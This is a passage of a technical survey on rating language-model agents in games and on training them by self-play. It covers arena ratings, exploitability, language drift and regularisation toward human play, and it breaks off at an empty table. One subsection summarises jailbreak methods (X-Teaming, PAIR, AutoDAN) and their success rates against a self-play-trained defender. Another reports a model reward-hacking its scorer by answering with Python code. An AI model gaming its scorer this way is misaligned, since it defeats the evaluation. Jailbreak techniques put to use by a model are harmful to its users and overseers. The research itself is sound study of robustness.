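Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to deal with cycles and copies. The method uses a game in which two players each pick an agent from the pool, and a player's payoff rises with its agent's chance of beating the other. The equilibrium is a mix of agents that no other mix beats on average. If there are several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads its probability most evenly. An agent's rating is its average payoff against that mix.

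We can apply this to the 20 agents using the win rate minus 50% as the payoff. (Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds, which is infinite when one side always wins.) Without X, the equilibrium is always to pick A. A then scores 0 and each ordinary agent scores −40 points. With X, the equilibrium picks A 25% of the time, X 33%, and one of the 18 ordinary agents 42%. Every agent has a 50% win rate against this mix, so all 20 score 0.

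A therefore loses its false lead as soon as X enters. Ten more copies of X wouldn't change any rating, because they would split X's 33%. But the method can't add a missing opponent, so A still comes first if nobody enters X. Balduzzi and colleagues describe this limit as "garbage in, garbage out".

Even with X in the pool, a Nash average doesn't measure exploitability. All 20 agents score 0, although A's worst win rate is 0% and X's is 20%. Small changes in the results can also abruptly change the equilibrium and the ratings.

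Nash averaging covers only two-player zero-sum games. Other games can have many unrelated equilibria, which are hard to compute, and the ratings would depend on which one we chose. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Deviation Ratings* by using a coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a referee who draws a line-up of agents, one for each player, from a fixed probability distribution. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the draw and always using one particular agent. The ratings come from four steps:

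1. For each agent, define the deviation gain as what a player would gain by always using that agent instead of following the draw.
2. Find the distribution that makes the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
3. Fix the gains that can't go any lower as the ratings of those agents.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining agents until each has a rating.

The highest possible rating is 0. Marris and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, the ratings exist, are unique and don't change when someone adds a copy. For the 20 agents, the method gives the same ratings as Nash averaging, both with X and without it, so it has the same limitation.

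### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. It began with chess in 2025, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced leaderboards for Werewolf and poker. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leaderboards work.

The Werewolf board covers 31,472 eight-player games. Raw win rates depend partly on which roles a model happens to get, so the board instead uses the equilibrium rating method from *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). As in Nash averaging, an equilibrium determines how much each opponent counts, so adding redundant entrants doesn't change the ratings. The method also splits a model's rating into contributions from each role, where 0 means breaking even. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example,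 had a negative contribution from the Seer role.

In two-player poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands, and the board reports the average number of big blinds won per 100 hands. Eight models from early 2026 appear on both boards:

| Model | Werewolf equilibrium rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 46.6 |
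| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% | −19.2 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | −94.9 |

A model's average poker result doesn't show how it did against each opponent. Grok 4 came third out of ten models but won more than half of its matches against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from large wins over weak models, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro.

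The board does show that GPT-5 mini is highly exploitable. It lost more than 75 big blinds per 100 hands, which is what it would have lost by folding every hand. Since the players swap seats and replay the same cards, the game's value is 0, so GPT-5 mini's exploitability is at least 95 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.2 had a winning record against all nine opponents, so the board shows no weakness in it. But a best response might still win heavily against it, as one could against the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested.

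The poker models had some chance to adapt to their opponents. Each match lasted 100 hands, the models could read the record of earlier hands, and the organisers revealed both players' cards after each hand. But the arena admitted only leading models with default settings and no fine-tuning, so nobody could enter an opponent built to beat GPT-5.2.

Game Arena has since grown to ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that stops assigning games to a pair of models as it becomes confident which is stronger. This cut the number of games by about 62%. The scheduler computes its confidence from a Bradley–Terry fit, which assumes that each model's skill is a single number. In the 20-agent arena, A's results against the ordinary agents would soon give the scheduler high confidence that A is stronger than X, so it would stop scheduling the only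 pairing that shows A can be exploited. A would then have fewer recorded losses to X, and its rating would rise further.

### Secret Mafia at NeurIPS 2025

Ratings also depend on whether the opponents can play the game at all. The NeurIPS competition drew 944 agents from 76 teams, which played 29,571 games of four kinds. *MINDGAMES* audits the results of the final stage:

| Game | Games with at least one error |
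|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% |
| Codenames, a word-association game for two teams | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf | 50.3% |

The zero for the prisoner's dilemma is partly due to the software, which replaced every invalid move with cooperation.

In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked small-model agent made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129. Opponents' errors ended 61 of those games early. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12. The ranking therefore partly rewarded agents for following the rules while others broke them. An agent rewarded this way may never have faced a competent liar, so its rating is poor evidence of how it would cope with one.

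*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* offers a partial remedy by estimating how reliably a model finishes games separately from how often it wins the valid ones. The organisers of the NeurIPS competition instead froze a reference pool of highly ranked small-model agents that rarely made errors. The pool has three teams' agents for Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four teams' agents for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games against the pool, and only its own rating changes.

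Testing against a public, frozen pool of agents makes results repeatable and removes most of the free wins. But developers can train against that pool, and its agents never adapt to the agent being tested. One team had already found that its agents had overfitted to particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto.

### What arenas do well

Arenas are efficient because one set of games rates every entrant, and nobody has to train an exploiter for each. They also test all agents under the same conditions, so the ratings are comparable, whereas an exploitability estimate depends on how hard someone searched for an opponent that could exploit the agent.

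Games are also harder to memorise than a fixed list of questions. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that chess models in Game Arena kept choosing a few familiar openings, so a second chess leaderboard starts each game from one of 20 popular openings. Shadarevian and colleagues generated 50 new games. Their ranking was better than a general ranking of model ability at predicting results on games the models had never played.

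Cycles also seem mild among general-purpose models. Of the 47 pairs of models that met in the same study, 41 had results that agreed with the ranking, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. A single ranking may therefore describe these models well, but the study's ranking included no purpose-built exploiters.

A fixed opponent from outside the pool can anchor the ratings. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) provides one for poker, a program that plays close to an equilibrium. Weak entrants to the pool can't inflate an agent's score against it. But an agent can break even against an equilibrium opponent and still lose heavily to an exploiter.

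### An arena with exploiters

Organisers could keep the ordinary table and add a second contest aimed at its leaders:

1. They freeze the three top agents, including their prompts and parsers.
2. Other teams get a fixed number of practice games against each leader, then submit exploiters. An exploiter's prize depends only on how much it wins from its target.
3. The organisers replay the best exploiters in new games, so that a lucky run doesn't count.
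4. They publish each leader's worst result next to its rating, along with the number of practice games.

In the 20-agent arena, X would win the prize for beating A, although it would finish last in the ordinary table. The organisers should leave the exploiters' games out of the ordinary ratings, because several teams may submit versions of the same attack, which would distort the averages as the ten copies of X did.

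Searching for exploits could add relatively few games to an arena. A search over 60 prompts with 20 games each takes 1,200 games, so attacking three leading agents would take 3,600, or about 11% of the number played for the Werewolf leaderboard. Werewolf would probably need more, since one player has limited influence on the result.

The worst results would be comparable only between agents that faced the same number of practice games and equally capable attackers. Agents outside the top three would have no figure.

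## Robustness of models trained by self-play on games

Several research groups have fine-tuned language models through self-play on word, board and bargaining games. Most wanted to know whether this improves reasoning, so they tested their models mainly on mathematics and logic questions, and on a few games against fixed opponents. In the main experiments of the six studies below, nobody trained an exploiter against the finished model, but some of the results still put a lower bound on exploitability.

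### SPIRAL

*SPIRAL* trains a model on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade resources that each values differently. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1, even in the trading game, and a draw gives both 0. A training step has four parts:

1. One model plays both seats. The weights are the same, and only the prompt tells the model which player it is.
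2. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move. Only the move affects the game.
3. After the game, the program subtracts from each player's payoff the running average for that seat in that game.
4. Training makes a player's text more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The third part, subtracting a separate average payoff for each seat, matters because one seat is often better. By the end of training, the first player won 62% of self-play games. If that player averages +0.25 and the second player −0.25, a win counts as 0.75 for the first player and 1.25 for the second. The two players' payoffs cancel, so a single average for both seats would always be 0, and training would partly reward the model for having the better seat. Without the separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 steps, and its score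 on mathematics questions fell from 35% to 12%.

After 400 steps, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 44.5% on eight reasoning tests, up from 34.0%. The researchers also played it against Gemini-2.0-Flash, in the three training games and three games it had never seen:

| Game | Before training | After self-play | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
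| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| Simple Negotiation | 15.6% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Snake (unseen) | 7.8% | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| Pig Dice (unseen) | 0.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Truth and Deception (unseen) | 49.6% | 84.0% | 75.5% |

Much of this gain probably comes from learning to follow the rules. The starting model was a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. It did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Its self-play games lasted 1.7 moves on average, compared with 9.6 after training, so many probably ended with an illegal move. An instruction-tuned model without the game training (last column) did nearly as well overall as the trained model and better at negotiation. Pig Dice depends heavily on luck, so a win rate of 99.8% suggests that Gemini played it very badly.

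The skills carried over to harder versions of the training games, such as tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board. The model's average win rate against Gemini fell from 47% to 36% on these versions, while the win rate of a model trained only to imitate 25,000 winning games fell from 39% to 18%.

The researchers trained against frozen opponents, but those opponents were other companies' models. A copy of Qwen trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%. The researchers used this run to show that training against a fixed opponent improves general reasoning less than self-play does. Repeating the run with the finished self-play model as the frozen opponent would have measured that model's exploitability.

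### Adversarial Taboo and board games

An earlier study, *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024), trained Llama-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B on a word game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker who knows a secret word tries to make the defender say it, but must not say it first. The defender wins by announcing a correct guess and loses if the guess is wrong. The models first learned to imitate the winner's messages in games that GPT-4 had played against itself. Then, for three rounds, each model played against itself over a vocabulary of 50,000 common words and trained on the winners' messages. Llama-2's average on reasoning and knowledge tests rose from 49.2 to 52.6, with about 1 point of that coming from the imitation stage.

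The opponents were GPT-4 and the models' own earlier and later versions. The win rate against GPT-4 rose with every round. But the models had first learned by imitating games from GPT-4, so it was a familiar opponent. The win rates also exclude games in which a player broke the rules.

In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B on six games, including board and card games. They scored each move by how often the player who made it went on to win, then fine-tuned the model to favour moves whose player won more than half the time. They compared training against random players, search programs of different strengths and the model itself, and self-play worked best. They suggest that evenly matched games give a more varied and balanced mix of good and bad moves to learn from.

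The finished model had an average win rate of 54.8% against GPT-4, 64.8% against GPT-3.5 and 70.2% against a random player. Its average was 10.6% against a program that searches ahead by simulating games, and it lost every game of Connect Four and Nim to that program. Because the players took turns going first, the value of each of these two games is a 50% win rate. The model's exploitability in them is therefore 50 percentage points, the maximum, even though nobody had designed the search program to beat this model.

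Zhang, Rong and colleagues also found that the model's regret in Nim fell from 0.056 to 0.038, and they present this as progress toward equilibrium. But the model lost every game of Nim to the search program both before and after training, so its worst-case result had not improved even though its average move had.

### Attackers and defenders in one model

Self-play can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have one model play both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to disguise whether it is harmful. The defender answers, and a classifier judges the exchange. The defender earns points for giving harmless answers and for refusing only the harmful requests, and the attacker earns points for the opposite outcomes.

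They prove that at an equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, according to the judge. The proof assumes that refusing always scores 0. The defender could refuse everything, so its equilibrium score v is at least 0. The attacker can't gain by switching to another prompt, so no prompt pushes the defender's score below v, and therefore none pushes it below 0.

Training didn't reach this point. The researchers attacked the finished models with three methods that adapt to the target:

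| Attack on Qwen2.5-14B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, in which language models plan and carry out a conversation | 76% | 66% |
| PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites one prompt | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN, which optimises one prompt | 17.0% | 10.5% |

These success rates are lower bounds, and an attacker trained against the finished defender might do better. For comparison, the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. When the attacker and defender trained together, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. A defender that trains against a single tactic may learn to block only that one.

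*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu et al., 2025) describes a related system in which one copy of a model writes instructions and another follows them. A separate model scores the answers, and the writer gets a higher reward when the score is low. The evaluation compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, without an opponent. In some runs the follower exploited the scorer by answering most requests with Python code, which the scorer scored highly. Adding a quality score to both players' rewards fixed this, but the game was then no longer zero-sum.

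### Deal or No Deal

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) is the most informative study of how models trained by self-play do with unfamiliar partners. Liao, Tomlin and Klein trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players bargain over books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the full set is worth at most 10 points to a player. The players chat, then each secretly submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists add up exactly to the items available, each player gets what it listed. Otherwise both get 0.

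If a player's own items are worth X and the other's are worth Y to the other, the player's reward is

R = X + λY

With λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own points, so the game is partly competitive. With λ = 1 it is fully cooperative, and with λ = −1 it is zero-sum. For each version, the model played 500 games against a copy of itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the conversations that earned above-average rewards. They repeated this ten times.

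They also recruited people online, who could play up to 40 games each and earned 20 cents per point in the partly competitive version. These are the results for that version:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Score with people | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Games with a copy that ended in a deal | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Games with people that ended in a deal | 13.3% | 76.5% |

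Players score only when they make a deal, so dividing the average score by the share of games that end in a deal gives the average points per deal. When the model played with people, this was about 6.0 before training and 6.4 after. When it played with a copy of itself, it was about 5.9 before and 6.0 after. The trained model was therefore making many more deals, but they were hardly better. Liao and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In their games with people, scores tended to rise over the rounds of training, but the trend disappeared when they counted only games that ended in a deal.

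The model had mostly learned to follow the rules and to stop inventing items. The share of messages in which it lied about its values, made impossible proposals or broke an agreement fell from 27% to 6%. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 300 games between people was much cheaper and did about as well, bringing its score with people to 4.8.

Further self-play could also make a model play worse with people while its self-play score barely changed. In one run, Liao and colleagues started from a model trained on GPT-4's games. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, its score with a copy of itself went from 5.8 to 5.6, while its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. In the cooperative version, scores with people peaked at 11.6 and began to fall before the tenth round.

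Self-play failed in the zero-sum version of the game. Two copies of a model always average 0 in a zero-sum game, so the researchers tracked how often the copies made a deal, which rose over the rounds. But each round's model also played 100 games against GPT-4, and these showed no significant improvement. About 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal.

The cause was that the model had learned to submit the list of items the other player should get, instead of its own. Suppose there are three books, two hats and a ball, and the players agree that A gets the books and B gets the rest. If both players are copies of this model, each writes the other's share, so the lists still add up and they have a deal, with the shares swapped. If B is a normal player, it writes its own share, so both lists contain the hats and the ball and there is no deal.

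Failing to make a deal carries no penalty in the zero-sum version, so the model may have looked safe in its results against GPT-4 and people. An opponent who knew the model's habit could have beaten it badly by offering it everything except the ball. The model would then list only the ball, and the opponent would list all the rest.

### Why self-play produces such habits

When few games succeed, the model learns to copy whatever happened in those that do. Liao and colleagues found that few early games in the zero-sum version ended in a deal, so those that did, including the ones with swapped lists, had a large influence on training. A habit that works with a copy of the model then becomes more common in both players, and nothing in training penalises it.

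Self-play also narrows the range of tactics. Suppose a bargaining model opens politely in 60% of games and firmly in 40%, and that against a copy of itself, polite openings succeed 50% of the time and firm openings succeed 40% of the time. Fine-tuning on the successes multiplies the ratio of polite to firm openings by 50/40 = 1.25 each round. If the success rates stay the same, after ten rounds the model opens firmly only 7% of the time, so it gets little practice at answering a firm opening, which strangers may use often. In the partly competitive version of Deal or No Deal, the conversations became shorter and the vocabulary shrank, which fits this account.

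Models trained by self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. For example, the agent from the first section that plays rock half the time could do this if, each round, it learned to copy the moves that won against itself. Cheng et al. and Liao et al. used roughly this rule.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.20 |
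| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |

In self-play, an agent can return to where it started after six rounds even if each version scores 52.5% against the one before it, counting a tie as half a win. The model in *SPIRAL* scored between 50.9% and 52.3% against its version from 16 steps earlier, which could equally mean steady progress or a cycle. Its rising win rate against Gemini is better evidence of progress.

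### What past opponents change

A buffer of past opponents stores earlier versions of the agent, which the learner also plays against. In the example, the six versions together play each move a third of the time. No move wins more often than another against that mixture, so the agent stops changing its play just to beat its latest version, but the newest version may still favour rock.

There is little evidence from language models. Zhang, Rong and colleagues trained each new version against only the one before it, and the third version did slightly worse than the second. They attribute this to overfitting from repeated training. A buffer of one past opponent is very small, so the result is weak evidence about larger buffers.

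A buffer also contains only past versions of the model itself. If every version since the second round swaps its lists in Deal or No Deal, adding those versions to the training opponents only reinforces the habit. Training against other models helps more. In Ye and colleagues' Werewolf experiments, a model that trained against a mix of models beat GPT-4o far more often than one that trained only against itself.

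Liao and colleagues suggest that self-play could make a language model more robust because the model has learned from the writing of many people and can imitate different characters, so playing against itself may be a little like playing against a varied group. They also note that ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to its partner, which would explain why their cooperative and partly competitive models did well with people.

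### Why the zero-sum guarantee may fail

The guarantee from the first section applies only to the average of the strategies used in self-play, and only if both players' regret approaches zero. In the rock-paper-scissors table, that average has an exploitability of 0, but each individual version has an exploitability of at least 0.20.

Regret also counts strategies that the learner never tried, but a model being fine-tuned learns only from messages it writes. If a winning message comes up in one game in a million, there is about a 5% chance of seeing it at least once in 51,200 games, the number of samples in *SPIRAL*'s 400 training steps. Latent Space Policy Optimization, described earlier, uses a solver that tracks regret, but only for a short list of message types.

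The usual proof also assumes that the players learn separately. In most of these systems, both players share one set of weights, so an update that helps the attacker may weaken the defender. Cheng et al., Kuba et al., and Liu, Jiang et al. also penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. This penalty keeps the model's language sensible but can also prevent it from reaching the equilibrium.

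The game may not be zero-sum either. Liu, Jiang and colleagues reward both players for correct formatting and reward the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request. These bonuses help training, but they let one player gain without the other losing, so the proof no longer covers the game the model learns.

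## Language drift and staying close to human play

Training on reward can change an agent's language as well as its strategy. In the self-play experiments on Deal or No Deal, for example, the agents' vocabulary shrank. Researchers call this gradual departure from ordinary human use "language drift". An agent whose language has drifted may misread an ordinary offer, or reveal information through a habit that its training partner ignored. Keeping the agent close to human play reduces drift but doesn't necessarily make the agent hard to exploit.

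### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish drift in grammar, in meaning and in conventions. They used a game in which two agents see the same two pictures, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker writes a sentence, the listener picks a picture, and both earn a reward if the choice is right.

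| Kind of drift | Example |
|---|---|
| Grammar | "Is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?" |
| Meaning | "An old teaching" comes to mean "an old man" |
| Conventions | "Mike has a hat" identifies one picture, although it is true of both |

The grammar and meaning examples come from *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020). The hat sentence comes from the picture game, where the trained listener chose correctly but a person could only guess. The two agents had learned to attach some extra meaning to it, perhaps that the hat was yellow.

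Drift in conventions is hard to notice because every sentence can be correct English. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with a speaker that could only choose among captions people had written. As they let reward training change more parts of the two agents, the trained listener's success rose from 88% to 96%, while human listeners' success fell from 92% to 88%.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) report in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* that negotiating agents in a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues started with human language but quickly drifted from it once they trained on reward.

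Lee and colleagues measured drift with a translation game. One agent translates French into English, and another translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation, for the English and the German:

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the game | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
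| Plus a reward for likely English | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Plus a reward for matching a picture of the scene | 24.8 | 28.1 |

The German score improved steadily even as the English deteriorated. A reward for likely English isn't enough on its own, because a fluent sentence can have nothing to do with the message. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and writes that democracy is a political system. The picture reward helps rule out such sentences.

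### Drift in recent models

Newer language models drift too, but most of the evidence concerns their private reasoning. Reinforcement learning for reasoning typically rewards only the final answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the steps readable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes fragments of GPT-5's reasoning such as "Ear illusions". It also quotes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. This is an example of a style that users call "Claudish", and it appears in text that people do read. The example doesn't establish that reward training caused the style.

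Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics. They trained some copies to imitate worked solutions and rewarded others for correct answers. They then showed parts of each model's reasoning, without the question, to other models and checked whether those models could guess its answer. Reasoning from the reward-trained copies of Llama and Gemma was harder to follow than reasoning from the copies trained to imitate. There was almost no difference between the Qwen copies. Qwen had solved about 61% of the questions before training, so it had less new behaviour to discover.

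The reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were also worse at following the reasoning of copies trained with other random seeds. Each run had drifted in its own direction, much as pairs of Hanabi players settle on different private codes. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on a single dataset, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown.

We can't predict from these results how far an agent's messages to an opponent will drift. If the opponent is frozen, the messages have to keep working on it, which limits drift. In self-play, both copies change together, so they can settle on new meanings without losing reward.

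Some narrowing of vocabulary happens without training. *CORE* (2025) reports that language models use less varied wording when talking to copies of themselves than when talking to other models, especially in cooperative settings. Researchers who measure drift in self-play should therefore compare trained copies with untrained copies playing the same game.

### Keeping an agent's language human

One remedy is to mix in supervised data. At each training step, the agent learns partly from the game's reward and partly from imitating human text. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

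L = L_game + α × L_imitation

where a larger α gives the human text more weight. Lu and colleagues point out that this depends on the quality of the human data, which may be noisy, scarce or only loosely related to the game.

Another remedy is to rerank a language model's samples. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a speaker to write captions, then froze it. For each target, the speaker wrote 20 captions and sent the one that a small separate network, trained on the game's reward, scored highest. The reward could therefore change which caption the speaker sent but not how it wrote captions.

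The table shows how often listeners found the right picture in the harder version of the game, where random guessing scores 50%:

| Speaker | Listener trained with it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates human captions, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Imitation first, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Imitation first, then reward with a penalty on drift | 79% | 69% |
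| Reward and imitation together, equal weight | 90% | 69% |
| Best reranker | 83% | 86% |

The reranker was the only one of these reward-trained speakers that people understood better than the speaker that just imitated captions. However, it has to choose from the frozen model's 20 samples, so it can't help if none of them suits the situation.

Lazaridou and colleagues also replaced the learning listener with a frozen one trained on human captions, which raised people's success with the penalised speaker from 69% to 75%.

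Lu and colleagues' method, seeded iterated learning, needs no human data after the start. It repeats five steps:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener, the "students", to make two "teachers".
2. Train the teachers together on the game's reward for a short time.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many situations.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate those messages, but stop after a limited number of steps.
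5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to understand it.

The limit in step 4 matters because a short period of imitation favours regular patterns over the odd usages that the teachers have just invented. Lu and colleagues tested the method on a game with 3,125 objects, each described by five properties. The method preserved the original meanings of the words better than reward training alone or reward training mixed with supervised data, and it scored higher on the task. It also reduced drift in the translation game. But the student only imitates its teachers, so nothing corrects the language if it drifts a little in every cycle.

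### A penalty on distance from human play

The remedy with the clearest mathematics subtracts a penalty from the agent's payoff when it behaves differently from people. Let h(a) be the probability that a person would choose message or move a, p(a) the agent's probability, and Q(a) the average payoff of a. The agent maximises

Σ_a p(a) Q(a) − λ KL(p, h)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, h) = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a)/h(a)), is 0 when the agent behaves exactly like people and grows as it departs from them. The number λ sets how much the departure costs. The solution, which Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, give for language models, is

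p(a) = h(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, call the solution p*. Substituting it into the objective turns the objective into λ log Z − λ KL(p, p*). Since the divergence is never negative and is 0 only when p = p*, no other strategy does better.

Suppose people choose message A 70% of the time and message B 30%, and B is worth 1 point more. With λ = 1, B gets a weight of 0.3 × e = 0.82 and A a weight of 0.7, so the agent chooses B 0.82/1.52 = 54% of the time. With λ = 0.25, B's weight is 0.3 × e⁴ = 16.4 and the agent chooses it 96% of the time.

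Unusual messages need a much larger advantage. If people write message C once in a million times, then with λ = 1, C must be worth about 13.5 points more than A before the agent uses it as often as A. With λ = 0.25, C must be worth about 3.4 points more.

If h is the same for every move, the formula becomes the quantal response rule described earlier, in which better moves are more likely.

Free text allows too many possible messages to compute the sum over all of them. Training instead calculates log p − log h for each message the agent writes and subtracts λ times the result from the reward. This requires a model that can assign a probability to any message, so in practice h comes from a model trained to imitate people.

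For language models, h is often just the starting model. Kuba and colleagues measure the distance from the model as it was before self-play. Alami and colleagues use a blend of the starting model and the previous version. This improved scores on some question benchmarks, but they didn't test the model against opponents. Staying close to a starting model preserves its weaknesses as well as its language. If the starting model accepts 5 points out of 100 when a message misstates the rules, it is not penalized for continuing to do so.

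Sullivan and Koller prove that limiting drift always limits the reward a model can reach. This is a weaker objection to the penalty above than it seems, because they measure drift with the divergence reversed, as KL(h, p), which grows without limit as the model stops making mistakes that people make. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model that gets it wrong once in 10,000 tries has a drift of about 0.6, and one that gets it wrong once in 100 million tries has a drift of about 1.5, even if both write perfect English. Under the penalty above, a model that is always right has a divergence from people of only log(1/0.9), or about 0.11.

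The proof therefore doesn't establish that making language readable must lower performance. Sullivan and Koller also cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, who found that a penalty for mixing languages made the model's reasoning more readable but lowered its performance. In the translation game, by contrast, the rewards that limited drift also improved the German.

### Human-regularised Diplomacy agents

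The best tests of this penalty come from Diplomacy without messages, where players can signal only through their moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to imitate human players and used it as h in a search for good moves. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better.

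*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the penalty to self-play. Two versions of its agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, so an even share of the score was about 14%. The two versions averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13%.

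An agent can still drift if it starts from human play. One agent began as an imitation of people and then trained by self-play without the penalty for departing from human play. Its predictions of human moves got worse during training, and it scored 15% in a mixed pool of agents, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

Diplodocus was only loosely tied to human play. When it planned a move, it assumed that the players had values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own move with λ = 0.0001. At that value, the penalty for a move that people would make one time in a million was only about 0.001, in a game where total scores add up to 1. It avoided very strange moves because it considered only those to which its network gave a high probability. Much of its success with people therefore probably came from expecting others to behave like humans rather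 than from copying human behaviour.

### Does staying close to human play prevent exploitation?

Staying close to human play should give an agent some protection against exploitation. Such an agent spends most of its time in situations that its training data cover well, and it can interpret messages the way people usually mean them. It is therefore less likely to have a habit like the swapped lists in Deal or No Deal, which would hurt its results against almost any opponent.

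But human habits can also be exploited. Suppose people play rock half the time, like the rock-heavy agent in the first section, whose exploitability was 0.25. If two copies of an agent train with the penalty at λ = 1 until neither can improve, both play about 46% rock, 32% paper and 22% scissors. Their exploitability is 0.24, only slightly lower than people's. With λ = 0.1, it falls to about 0.03.

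Jacob and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies in their algorithm approach an equilibrium to within an error proportional to λ. To see why in a game with one message each, suppose both players have trained until neither can improve its penalised payoff. An opponent who then switches to another strategy q can gain at most λ KL(q, h), because a larger gain would exceed the penalty, and the switch would have improved the opponent's penalised payoff.

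The limit is useful against opponents who behave like people. Suppose payoffs are between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.01. If the opponent adopts a tactic that people use in one game out of 100, in their usual wording, the divergence is log 100 = 4.6 and the opponent gains at most 0.046. But an adversary doesn't have to write like a person. If it sends a particular 30-token string with a probability of 10^−141, the divergence is about 325 and the limit is 3.2 points. No opponent can gain more than 2 points in this game, so the limit gives no protection against such a message. The agent also rarely encounters messages like this in training, because its partner incurs the same penalty for writing them.

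*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, published in 2020, has the most direct evidence on attacks. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) tested a network that imitates human players and an agent, SearchBot, that uses the network to propose moves and then searches for an equilibrium among them. One exploiter played against six copies of the target. The researchers also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses over 35 games per target. An even share is again about 14%:

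| Target | Trained exploiter | Expert players |
|---|---|---|
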